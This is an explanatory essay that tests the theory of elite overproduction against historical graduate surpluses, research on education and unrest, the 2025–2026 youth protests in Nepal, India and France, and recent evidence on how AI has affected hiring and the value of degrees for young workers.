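Americans have worried before about having too many graduates. In 1976 one economist published a warning about doctorates and another about ordinary degrees, and both warnings can now serve as a test.

Allan Cartter told the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education that universities were producing far more doctoral graduates than they could employ. In *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities*, Mintz (2026) recalls that university departments largely ignored the warning. Academic jobs had multiplied between the end of the Second World War and the early 1970s. Mintz, a historian who was looking for work soon afterwards, thinks people mistook this exceptional period for normal.

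The arithmetic behind such a warning is simple. If a professor trains eight doctoral students over a career and the number of professorships stays the same, only one of the eight can take over the professor's job. The other seven need new universities or different careers. In the field of history, the mismatch eased after the 1970s, and advertised jobs stayed fairly close in number to new doctorates until the financial crisis of 2008. Then jobs collapsed and never recovered. According to Smith, this happened because the country has largely finished building universities, tenured professors keep their posts for life, states cut funding, and fewer students choose history. Cartter's warning proved right in the long run, although it might have seemed wrong to someone who entered the market in the 1990s.

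Richard Freeman's *The Overeducated American* (1976) was about college graduates in general. The college wage premium had been falling since the early 1970s, as the large baby-boom generation left college and demand for graduates grew more slowly. Freeman described this decline correctly but did not expect the boom of the 1960s to return. The premium rose steeply from about 1980, and within a decade it was higher than before the fall.

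Economists usually explain the recovery of the college wage premium by changes in both supply and demand. Young men had less reason to go to college once degrees brought smaller rewards and the Vietnam draft, which students could postpone, had ended, and the generations after the baby boom were smaller. Meanwhile, computers increased the demand for people who could do analytical work. The premium also rose because real wages for men without a college degree, as Turchin notes, have stagnated since the late 1970s.

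A surplus of people seeking a few top positions can grow without any fall in the graduate earnings premium, which weakens a common objection to Turchin. The investment writer William Bernstein argues in Advisor Perspectives (2023) that if the United States had too many elites, its graduates would not earn so much more than everyone else. He adds that liberal arts graduates catch up with science and engineering graduates by the age of 40. This is a good argument against a general glut of graduates like the one Freeman described, but a poor one against a surplus of candidates for top positions.

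The premium has been shrinking slowly since about 2000. Smith thinks the most likely reason is that the country sent so many people to college that it created a glut of educated workers. If so, Freeman's diagnosis would be correct again a generation later. The two warnings of 1976 turned out differently because almost any employer can hire someone with a bachelor's degree, but only a university can hire a professor. Demand for graduates grew when technology and the economy changed, while the number of professorships depended on the number of universities and their enrollment.

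## Do frustrated graduates make unrest more likely?

People often conflate three claims about education and unrest: that more education brings more protest, that education without suitable jobs brings more protest, and that education without suitable jobs brings violence or revolution. The link between education and protest is well supported. There is some evidence that poor job prospects strengthen this link, and much less that surplus graduates cause violence.

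### Education and the form of unrest

In *Students and protests* (2023), Ustyuzhanin, Sawyer and Korotayev compared countries around the world and found that anti-government protest rises with the share of students in the population, after allowing for other differences between countries. Disappointment need not be the cause. Students have flexible hours, study close together and seldom have children to feed or a job to lose, so a country that doubled its student numbers might well see more demonstrations even if every student had a good job waiting.

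Civil war, by contrast, is less likely in countries with more schooling. *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, covers 161 countries between 1960 and 1999. A country with average characteristics had an 11.5 per cent risk of a civil war starting in any five-year period. If the share of boys in secondary school was ten percentage points higher, the risk fell to 8.6 per cent. Collier and Hoeffler reason that a young man with schooling has more to lose by joining a rebel army. However, they could not fully separate the effect of schooling from that of wealth, because richer countries also have more schooling.

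Barakat and Urdal's *Breaking the Waves?* (2009) bears more directly on the theory because it considers education together with large young generations, which Turchin's index also counts. It covers 120 countries from 1970 to 2000. Large numbers of young men raised the risk of armed conflict most where few of them had been to secondary school. If educated young men without prospects were the main danger, the risk should have been greatest where many had been to secondary school. The result is weaker evidence about universities, since a country can send most boys to secondary school and still have few university graduates.

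Østby, Urdal and Dupuy systematically reviewed 42 statistical studies of education and political violence in *Does Education Lead to Pacification?* (2019). Most of the evidence suggests that schooling makes violence less likely, although unequal schooling between ethnic or religious groups can make it more likely. Much of this research concerns poor countries, where the alternative to secondary school is often no school at all, so it cannot show what happens in a rich country when lawyers and programmers lose their career prospects.

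The findings seem to conflict mostly because researchers measured different outcomes. In *Education and Revolutions* (2023), Ustyuzhanin and Korotayev found that where people have more schooling, revolutionary movements are more likely to be unarmed. So education seems to bring more demonstrations and fewer armed uprisings. Most of the American events that seemed to confirm the 2010 forecast were peaceful demonstrations, and a more educated population would produce more of these with or without a surplus of elites. But education levels rise slowly, so they cannot explain a tenfold jump within a few years.

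### Degrees without matching jobs

To find out whether poor prospects make educated people protest more, researchers need to compare people with similar schooling and different careers. Campante and Chor did this in "The People Want the Fall of the Regime" (2014), using the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in many countries. They estimated each person's expected income from their schooling, age and other characteristics, then compared it with the person's actual income. Someone who could expect 40,000 dollars a year and earns 25,000 has a shortfall of 15,000. Educated people with such a shortfall were more likely to have taken part in protests.

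Campante and Chor doubt that grievance alone explains any link between frustrated graduates and unrest. They emphasise opportunity cost, which here means the pay that people give up when they spend time on politics. A lawyer with a full diary loses money by organising a march, while an unemployed lawyer with the same skills loses very little. This explanation does not require anyone to feel humiliated or to have hoped for an elite position.

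Cause and effect are hard to separate in the survey. It asks whether people have ever taken part in a demonstration, so the protest may have come years before the low income. Committed activists may also choose badly paid work, though Campante and Chor think this choice is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Their evidence on countries fits that view, since governments were more likely to lose power where education levels had risen and the economy was weak. But a government can lose power in an ordinary election, without a revolution.

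Campante and Chor applied the argument to the Arab Spring. Between 1980 and 2010, the average adult's schooling rose from about three years to about seven in both Egypt and Tunisia, among the fastest increases in the world, while job prospects for the young remained poor. People readily turn to this explanation. For example, early reports described Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian fruit vendor whose death set off the uprisings, as an unemployed graduate, although he had not finished secondary school.

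Korotayev, Issaev and colleagues, in *Developing the Methods of Estimation and Forecasting the Arab Spring*, tried to measure how much frustrated graduates contributed to the unrest. They scored each Arab country from 1, for isolated protests, to 7, for a successful revolution, and looked for conditions that explained the scores. They built on a model by the economist Sergey Tsirel, which combined youth unemployment and the share of graduates among the young unemployed into one factor. That factor was statistically significant (p = 0.0015), as were the type of political system, the share of underprivileged groups and recent experience of war. Together, the four accounted for 93.5 per cent of the variation between countries.

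That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the reported statistics imply a sample of fewer than twenty countries. With so few cases, four well-chosen factors can fit almost any pattern. Korotayev and colleagues then showed that the result was fragile. The apparent effect of a similar factor, which they called "combustible material", depended on what else they included in the model. The effects below are standardised, so 0.57 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the factor goes with a rise of 0.57 standard deviations in the outcome.

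| Outcome | Other factors in the model | Effect of "combustible material" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of upheaval | recent conflict | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| Scale of upheaval | recent conflict, type of political system | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| Scale of upheaval | recent conflict, political order, internal divisions, foreign influence | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Number of deaths | recent conflict, political order, internal divisions, foreign influence | −0.02 | 0.93 |

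The effect disappears once the model includes internal divisions, a measure that covers conflicts within the elite as well as ethnic and tribal ones. Korotayev and colleagues explain that the two factors are so closely correlated (r = 0.66) that the model cannot separate their effects. Which row of the table to believe depends on what caused the divisions. If unemployed graduates helped to set elites against each other, as structural-demographic theory holds, then including divisions removes part of the graduates' real effect. If the divisions came from old tribal or religious quarrels, including them is correct, and the graduates mattered little. We cannot tell which explanation is right from fewer than twenty countries whose protests also inspired one another.

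The last row is easier to interpret. The number of people killed was unrelated to the graduate factor but strongly related to foreign influence, with an effect of 0.70. Unemployed graduates may have helped start the Arab uprisings, but they do not seem to have determined how deadly each one became.

Tsirel also suggested why the relationship might be hard to see in any data. Suppose that everyone has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before they will join. If F(N) is the number of people willing to protest once N others are protesting, the crowd stops growing when F(N) = N. In a 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a crowd of 100 has one person with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead,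 only the first person would protest. Two countries with almost the same number of angry graduates could therefore have very different levels of unrest, and discontent could grow for a long time without any visible effect.

### Votes and violence

Most disappointed people never protest, but they may vote differently. Kurer and Van Staalduinen's *Disappointed Expectations* (2022) used German data that followed households for decades to compare the social status people could expect, estimated from their childhood circumstances, with the status they reached as adults. Those who fell short were less likely to support mainstream parties. This is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor voters because it measures the gap between hopes and outcomes that Smith emphasised in his version of the theory. But the study was not limited to graduates, and voting for a radical party is a normal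 part of democracy.

Evidence that frustrated graduates turn to violence comes mainly from research on terrorism. For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographies of Islamist militants from the Muslim world. Nearly half of those who had been to university and whose subject was known had studied engineering, far more than engineering's share of students. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects, was the exception. Elsewhere, development stalled just after governments had encouraged their most ambitious students into technical subjects. Gambetta and Hertog think disappointment is only part of the explanation, because engineers were also overrepresented among militants in Western countries, where they could find work.

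This fits the theory's claim that a movement needs only a few educated organisers, though the militants were a tiny fraction of the disappointed engineers. Frustration alone cannot explain why one engineer joins a militant group, another emigrates and a third drives a taxi. That depends on which movements are recruiting, whom people know and how the state treats its opponents.

### Earlier surpluses

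In *The Problem of an Excess of Educated Men in Western Europe, 1800–1850* (1970), Lenore O'Boyle argued that Germany and France educated more men for the professions than they could employ, and that their discontent contributed to the revolutions of 1848. German law graduates could wait years, often unpaid, for a permanent state post. England had less of a surplus because business and industry offered educated men other careers. Mintz likewise concludes from the history of universities that how educated people fared has depended less on their numbers than on whether institutions could absorb them.

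The timing of the revolutions fits poorly with a simple version of O'Boyle's argument. German universities had almost 16,000 students around 1830 and about a quarter fewer in the 1840s. There could still have been a surplus of graduates after enrollment fell, since those already qualified were still waiting for posts, but the pressure was probably no longer growing when the revolutions began. Harvests had failed in the years before 1848, and a commercial crisis had put many people out of work.

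Most of the people who fought were not graduates either. The historian Eric Hobsbawm noted that only about fifteen of the some 300 people killed in the March fighting in Berlin came from the educated classes. After the fighting led to elections, educated men took over. State officials, judges and professors were by far the largest groups in the Frankfurt Parliament, which tried to write a constitution for a united Germany. This partly fits structural-demographic theory, in which elites lead and ordinary people make up most of their followers. But most of these leaders already held the posts that surplus graduates wanted, so they were established elites in conflict with their rulers, and only some of them can count as failed aspirants.

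South Korea in 1960, where Huntington found a great surplus of law graduates, raises a similar difficulty. Higher education had grown from about 8,000 students in 1945 to about 100,000, and in the spring of 1960 students brought down President Syngman Rhee. They demanded a new election after Rhee's party had blatantly rigged the one in March. Secondary-school pupils in Daegu had already marched in February, and local anger became a national uprising in April when the body of a teenage protester was found in Masan harbour. On 19 April, police killed more than a hundred people in Seoul and other cities. Rhee resigned a week later, after the army had declined to fire on the crowds.

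The participants were still students, many of them at school, so most had not yet had the chance to fail in the job market. Poor prospects may have made them readier to march, but we can't tell this from the size of the law schools. The military coup of May 1961 is arguably a better example of elite overproduction, because several of its planners had elite training, blocked careers and the means to act. They belonged to a class of officers whose promotions had stalled because the army had grown very fast during the Korean War and filled its upper ranks with men only slightly older than they were.

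A surplus of graduates can also occur without unrest, as it did in Japan. In 1991, 81 per cent of new university graduates there went straight into jobs, but after the property and stock market boom collapsed, the figure fell to 55 per cent in 2003. Large Japanese companies hire most of their staff directly from university and seldom take on people who failed to get a job when they graduated, so many of these graduates spent years in temporary work. The Japanese call the period the employment ice age. It caused a great deal of private misery but no wave of riots or mass movement against the state.

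The theory can accommodate this case because it also requires pressure from the general population and the state. Japan had relatively few young people, and people in their twenties now make up only about a tenth of its population. Its government had enormous debts but could borrow very cheaply. But the case counts against the simpler idea that graduates without good jobs will eventually protest in the streets. Orlandi and Turchin (2025) have since calculated a PSI for Japan from the 1990s onwards and projected it to 2050. According to Peter Turchin's website, they intend to compare the projection with events after ten years, which would make it one of the theory's few forecasts with a set date for checking.

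### Nepal and India

Commentators have linked the theory to the youth protests of 2025 and 2026, so it matters who protested and what they wanted. A government ban on 26 social media platforms triggered Nepal's protests in September 2025. Lichtenberg reports that within days young protesters had set fire to government buildings and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. At least 76 people died. Anger had already been building online over "Nepo Kids", politicians' children who posted pictures of their luxurious lives in a country with youth unemployment of about 21 per cent.

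Nepal's protests fit part of the theory. Young Nepalis believed that a small group was passing elite positions and wealth to its children, and the government fell quickly. But their complaint was about corruption and inherited privilege, and it would have made as much sense in a country with few graduates. The unemployment rate for all young people cannot show whether graduates were especially likely to take part.

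India comes closer to a revolt of disappointed aspirants. In May 2026 the country's chief justice, Surya Kant, compared certain activists and unemployed young people to cockroaches. He later said he had meant people with fraudulent degrees. The day after his original remark, Abhijeet Dipke, a 30-year-old graduate of Boston University, asked on X what would happen if all the cockroaches came together. His post led to the Cockroach Janta Party, a parody of the governing BJP that grew into a protest movement. It mainly protested against leaks of national exam papers, including those for the medical school entrance exam. In July the education minister resigned.

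Young Indians in this movement were competing for a fixed number of places, and they took to the streets because of evidence that some of their rivals had cheated. If 2,000 candidates compete for 100 places, 1,900 fail, whether or not cheats take 50 of the places. Cheating therefore does not change a measure of the surplus, but it gives every honest candidate who failed a reason to feel robbed.

### The French school protests

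The French movement is the best documented, because a survey team was in the field at the time. It began in Créteil, a suburb of Paris, on 18 September 2026, and pupils across the country blockaded their schools. They complained of absent teachers who were never replaced, dilapidated buildings, classes that sometimes had more than 40 pupils, and Parcoursup, the national platform that allocates places in higher education. In *Mobilisation lycéenne*, Deschavanne (2026) counted hundreds of people injured, thousands of arrests and tens of millions of euros in damage by 9 October. On 17 October the pupils joined trade unions and the yellow vests, a movement that began in 2018, in demonstrations against the cost of living, and there was serious violence in Paris.

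The economist Yann Algan surveyed 1,077 people aged 16 to 20 for the research centre CEPREMAP, before and after 17 October. CEPREMAP's *Ce que la colère des lycéens dit des colères françaises* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of them thought the movement's demands were justified. Support was much the same among the children of managers and of manual workers, and it reached 81 per cent among respondents who placed themselves on the right. A third wanted the movement to continue even if the government met its demands, as did more than half of those most worried about their future. Earlier movements, such as the 2006 protests against a new employment contract for young people, ended when the government withdrew a law, but this time there was no law to withdraw.

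These figures give the theory some support. Worry about the future made people more determined, and the belief that the economic pie was no longer growing mattered far more than purchasing power. People who believe this will see others' success as their own loss, which is how competition works in the theory when the number of elite positions is fixed. But the survey measured a belief, and people can hold it whether or not the number of good positions has changed.

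Algan's comparison of political groups suggests that job worries do not determine who protests. Young people close to the radical left and the radical right were equally worried about employment, and in both groups more than eight in ten thought democracy was working badly. But 35 per cent of the radical left were angriest about the rich and inequality, while 40 per cent of the radical right were angriest about immigration. Three-quarters of the radical right supported the movement but did not take part. Nearly four in ten of those who took part were close to the radical left, and 60 per cent of the radical left thought it legitimate to confront the police. Only about one in five of all respondents both took part and held this view.

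The two groups had the same worry about jobs but behaved quite differently, so something else determined who protested. CEPREMAP cites a 2024 review of protest research by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, which found that the best predictors of taking part are a sense of injustice and the feeling that nobody is listening, ahead of income or unemployment. Elite overproduction could still contribute by making more people feel unfairly treated, but an index that counts elites will miss the other sources of that feeling.

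Piketty (2026), in *Lycéens, étudiants*, offers a rival explanation that does not depend on a surplus of elites, in which young people are protesting against too little education. Between 2017 and 2026 the French higher education budget rose by 17 per cent, from 13.3 to 15.5 billion euros, while prices rose by 22 per cent and student numbers by about 15 per cent. Piketty concludes that spending per student fell by about 20 per cent, though his rounded figures imply a fall nearer to 17 per cent, which is still large. More pupils are earning technical and vocational qualifications, but the short practical courses designed for them have not expanded, so many end up in crowded university courses that do not suit them.

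Lack of money cannot fully explain the protests. In an interview in Réseau Bastille's *Mouvement lycéen* (2026), the sociologist Romain Huët notes that private schools and universities with good facilities joined in out of solidarity. He sees a generation worn out by continual selection. At each stage, young people have to present a convincing career plan to a platform such as Parcoursup or its equivalent for master's degrees.

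Other sociologists accept part of Turchin's diagnosis. Dubet (2026), in *Mobilisation lycéenne*, writes that degrees have multiplied much faster than the skilled jobs they are supposed to lead to. Young people must therefore study longer than their parents to get the same jobs, and the fear of downward mobility is spreading. Dubet and Duru-Bellat (2026), in *Comment être lycéen*, add that many pupils find meritocracy humiliating because those who fail are told that they deserved to. In this account, the pressure also affects pupils who never expected to join an elite but worry whether a degree will still get them an ordinary skilled job. The French problem is therefore more about the value of degrees than about access to elite positions.

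The value of a degree has fallen unevenly among graduates. *Jeunesse* (Dagnaud, 2026) appeared in the online magazine *Telos* three days before the protests began. It reports that nine in ten French people with a master's degree or equivalent had a job in 2023, six years after leaving education. But a considerable share had a job below their level of training, which the French call *déclassement*.

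| Qualification | Share in jobs below their level |
|---|---|
| Master's in humanities or social sciences | more than a third |
| Science, master's level | 23% |
| Business school | 18% |
| Engineering | 11% |
| Doctorate in a health profession | 6% |

Master's degrees have spread very fast in France. A quarter of people aged 25 to 34 have one, compared with 7 per cent of women and 9 per cent of men aged 55 to 64. A master's degree used to lead to a rising career, but now it mainly gives access to a skilled job.

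The sociologist Dagnaud nonetheless thinks it wrong to attribute young people's anger mainly to disappointment at work, and points also to climate change, international disorder and a broader loss of faith in merit, democracy and technological progress. Those born in the optimistic years before 2008 were brought up to expect a better future that did not come. Work is also less central to many of them than it was to their parents, so some may have chosen a job below their level. A study of people aged 15 to 29 by the think tank Le Cercle des économistes (2026) gives this view some support. It found that 51 per cent had felt overqualified in their first job, but 60 per cent would rather do work they like than be promoted. Many people who feel overqualified are evidently not trying to join an elite.

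The most useful test of the claim about jobs would be whether graduates in the fields with the most downgrading were more likely to protest. None of these figures show that. If frustrated careers were the cause, people with a master's in sociology should have protested much more than engineers of the same age and political views. A survey that recorded field of study, job, expectations and participation could check this, but most of CEPREMAP's respondents were too young to have a degree.

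On 30 October, *Le Monde* published an article by Pascal Riché on sociologists' objections to Turchin, with a headline stating that the theory of elite overproduction misses the point of young people's anger. A day later, the newspaper published an investigation of young French graduates' difficulties in finding suitable work, which presented Turchin's theory as part of the debate on access to university. The two articles are compatible, since French graduates may have good reason to resent their prospects, as the investigation found, while the pupils who protested that autumn were also angry about something else.

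In a June 2026 interview with *Le Figaro*, listed on his website, Peter Turchin said that all the ingredients for a major crisis in France were in place, including elite overproduction and the state of the public finances. Three months later the country had its most violent youth protests in years, and to that extent his warning was justified. But his theory predicts that failed aspirants will lead such a movement. The French protests began among teenagers who had not yet applied to university, and they kept marching without a recognised leader or party.

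## What has AI done to the value of a degree so far?

On 8 October 2026, while French pupils were blockading their schools, France's central bank published evidence that hiring of young people into permanent jobs had fallen most in occupations where AI can most easily do or speed up the work. Economists in the United States and Canada have looked for the same pattern and disagree about whether AI explains it. Theory alone cannot settle the question, because AI can either raise or lower the value of a degree.

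### How AI can lower the value

New graduates have learned mostly from textbooks and lectures, and AI developers train their models on much the same material. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, call this codified knowledge, which people have written down and can teach formally, and contrast it with tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, mentoring and repeated contact with real situations. A junior analyst who summarises documents, checks figures and drafts memos relies mainly on codified knowledge. AI therefore competes more directly with the analyst than with the manager who decides what to do about the memo.

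AI also helps people without a degree do work that used to need one. *Artificial intelligence and employment*, by the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, describes a "complexity rent", the income people earn because they understand procedures, standards and jargon that outsiders don't. Once anyone can ask AI to explain a contract or compare tenders, consultants, compliance staff and members of regulated professions lose some of that advantage.

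Whether this hurts graduates depends on which tasks AI takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. If software types in a tax adviser's receipts, the adviser spends more time on work that few people can do, so pay may rise even if firms need fewer advisers. If the software also works out the best way to file, many more people can do the job, and pay may fall. The consultancy PwC sorts job advertisements this way in the French edition of its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). Jobs in which AI does the basic work make up 22 per cent of advertisements and are thriving, while those in which AI takes on the complex work make up 52 per cent and are falling behind.

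The degree may also become a weaker signal of ability and diligence. Good essays used to be hard to write without those qualities. If AI can write them, grades are poorer evidence about students, and polished cover letters are poorer evidence about applicants. Employers could respond by relying more on supervised exams, interviews, work experience or the name of a selective university, and a degree from a famous university might then gain value while most others lost it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) tracked 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. AI World reports that they found junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that adopted generative AI, most of all for people with a middling educational background and less for those above and below them. This pattern fits that possibility, although it has other possible explanations.

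Much of the return on a degree comes later in a career, after a first job has provided experience that universities cannot. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work*, ask how young people will get that experience if entry-level hiring keeps shrinking. According to PwC, junior posts with high AI exposure are seven times as likely as the least exposed ones to require skills such as leadership and strategic thinking, which people usually learn at work. Each firm also has a reason to leave training to others, because it can hire experienced people from rivals.

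### How AI can raise it

When AI does part of a job and leaves the judgement to a person, good judgement becomes more productive. Demand for the service can grow too. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract, clients must order more than twice as many contracts for lawyers' total work to increase. That is plausible for services many people cannot now afford, but less so for those every company already buys. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) describes both replacement and extra demand, and concludes that studies cannot yet show which effect is larger.

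Licensing laws protect some degrees. A doctor must sign a prescription however good the software is, and a medical licence requires a medical degree. These laws help people who already hold a licence more than those still training for one, because a firm may need just as many signatures but fewer juniors to prepare the documents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea of complementary skills using records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic classifies each use as automating a task or assisting a person with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation, and assistive use made no clear difference. Among workers in their forties, automation made almost no difference, while assistive use was associated with employment growth about 2 points higher. So far, experienced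 workers seem to have received most of the gains.

### The American payroll study

The most influential evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. They compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

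Overall employment at these firms rose by 6 per cent, and even the most exposed occupations grew by 4 per cent, so there was no general loss of jobs to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, not from losses in the exposed ones. Across all occupations, employment of this age group fell by only 2 per cent, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11 per cent.

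Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures also fell, and young workers' departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Researchers studying California have found some signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, but the ADP records show nothing comparable.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, the three economists call their results descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. Other things changed at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work had become common. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed.

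Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for these alternatives by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

| Occupations matched on | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
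| remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| all three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The first three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last two easily could be, because each is smaller than about twice its standard error.

Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the result, but this test may miss what higher rates did to office jobs, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects manufacturing and construction. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the cause, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

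Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. To check for excess hiring elsewhere, the economists looked back to 2018. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points in the early pandemic and has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, which is hard to explain as a correction for excess hiring.

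However, the relative decline in the same figures did not speed up after ChatGPT's release, which is a difficulty for the AI explanation. It ran at about 5 points a year from mid-2020 until the release, and at slightly less than 5 points a year from then until June 2026. AI may have taken over as the cause just as the pandemic correction ended, but the pace of the decline shows no sign of that change.

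Matching occupations by their share of graduates halves the gap, and this result matters most for the value of a degree. If employers wanted fewer young graduates for some other reason, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the knowledge that degrees teach, matching on education removes part of that effect. Demand for young graduates has weakened in either case, but the two explanations differ on whether better AI will weaken it further.

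In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell whether or not the work was highly exposed to AI. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. The clearest evidence of an effect from AI is therefore in jobs that mostly do not require a degree, many of them probably clerical. Graduates can keep their advantage over non-graduates if AI is also removing the office jobs that non-graduates used to get.

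The gap may be this large only among ADP's customers, which tend to be larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's nationwide American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from education, health care and public administration. According to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, however, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

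### A comparison of graduates and non-graduates

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) doubts that AI is to blame for the weak job market of 2026. It compared groups of people instead of occupations. On its AI exposure scale, where the average occupation scores zero, Americans aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree score 1.00 and those without one score −0.61. EPI reasons that if AI were the cause, unemployment should have risen much more among the graduates. It rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years.

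EPI instead blames the general slowdown in hiring, which is large. Monthly hires fell from 4.4 per cent of all jobs in spring 2022 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026, about the same as in 2013. EPI also found that hiring fell less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in the economy as a whole. The information sector, which includes software publishing and the media, has lost 8.5 per cent of its jobs since 2023, but it employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates.

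This is good evidence that a slow labour market accounts for much of the trouble, but comparing unemployment rates can hide a loss of graduate jobs. Graduates who cannot find graduate work usually take other jobs and displace people without degrees, so unemployment could rise equally in both groups even if all the jobs originally lost were graduate jobs. EPI also reassures readers that 85 per cent of young graduates work in the four groups of occupations that have grown most since 2023. But about a quarter of those graduates work in two of the groups, services (such as restaurant work and personal care) and office support, where many jobs do not require a degree. The growth figures also cover workers of all ages, so experienced workers could account for most of the growth.

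### France and Canada

Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published that October. The study compared more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The study also compared firms and found no significant difference in headcount between those that reported using AI intensively and the rest. Fewer contracts were ending as well, which helps to explain how hiring could fall while the number of employees held up.

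Comparing occupations rules out a general slowdown as the cause, but not a shock specific to office work. Remote work is the obvious candidate, because juniors are harder to train from a distance. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs fell by 28 per cent, and that jobs are easier to automate the more they can be done remotely. American researchers disagree about how to separate the effects of AI and remote work. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records and found that the link remained.

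In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They did not try to isolate AI's effect, which they said they could not separate from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. Academica notes that growth was weaker for people without a bachelor's degree than for those with one, so a degree still helped. Another Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little sign that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring.

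The Bank of Canada agrees that AI has not changed the overall structure of the labour market. But The Logic reports that when the Bank compared the share of job seekers who find work in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, the gap grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. Exposure made practically no difference to how many workers lost or left their jobs.

These Canadian results can all be true. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people, and each year 15 leave and 15 join. If both numbers drop to 10, total employment stays at 100, but a third fewer newcomers get in. The change would show up in hiring data but not in total employment. *The Weakest Link*, from Canada's Centre for the Study of Living Standards, attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, and very little to lost jobs. Youth unemployment fell from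 14.6 per cent in September 2025 to 12.6 per cent in July 2026, according to Business Data Lab (2026), but that is still high compared with the years just before the pandemic.

### Pay, access and standing

Of pay, access to jobs and social standing, only access is clearly getting worse at present.

AI has had little visible effect on pay so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and no obvious link between exposure and the starting pay of young recruits. A European Central Bank analysis found that the risk of replacement by AI had no significant effect on differences in wage growth between American occupations after 2019. Pay could still fall later, since employers rarely cut wages quickly. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

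The college wage premium began to weaken long before generative AI. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues cite work by one of them, Chandar, that attributes a sizable share of the slowdown in its growth over recent decades to a decline in graduates' average skills. The premium compares only people who have jobs, so it is also a poor measure of AI's current effect. If ten graduates each earned 60,000 dollars and ten non-graduates each earned 40,000, the premium would be 50 per cent. If three of those graduates had never found work, the premium would still be 50 per cent, but the ten graduates would earn an average of 42,000 dollars, only 5 per cent more than the non-graduates.

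Graduates' access to jobs is worse on most measures. Read This Someday's *Graduating Into the Hardest Market in a Decade* cites EPI figures showing that unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 27 with a degree rose from 4.0 per cent in July 2023 to 5.3 per cent in March 2026. Graduates who find work are about as likely as before to get a job that needs a degree, since the New York Fed's underemployment rate has stayed a little above 40 per cent. In Britain the decline began too early for AI to have started it. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger report that 42 per cent of graduate workers outside London are in jobs that do not require a degree, up from 31 per cent in 1993.

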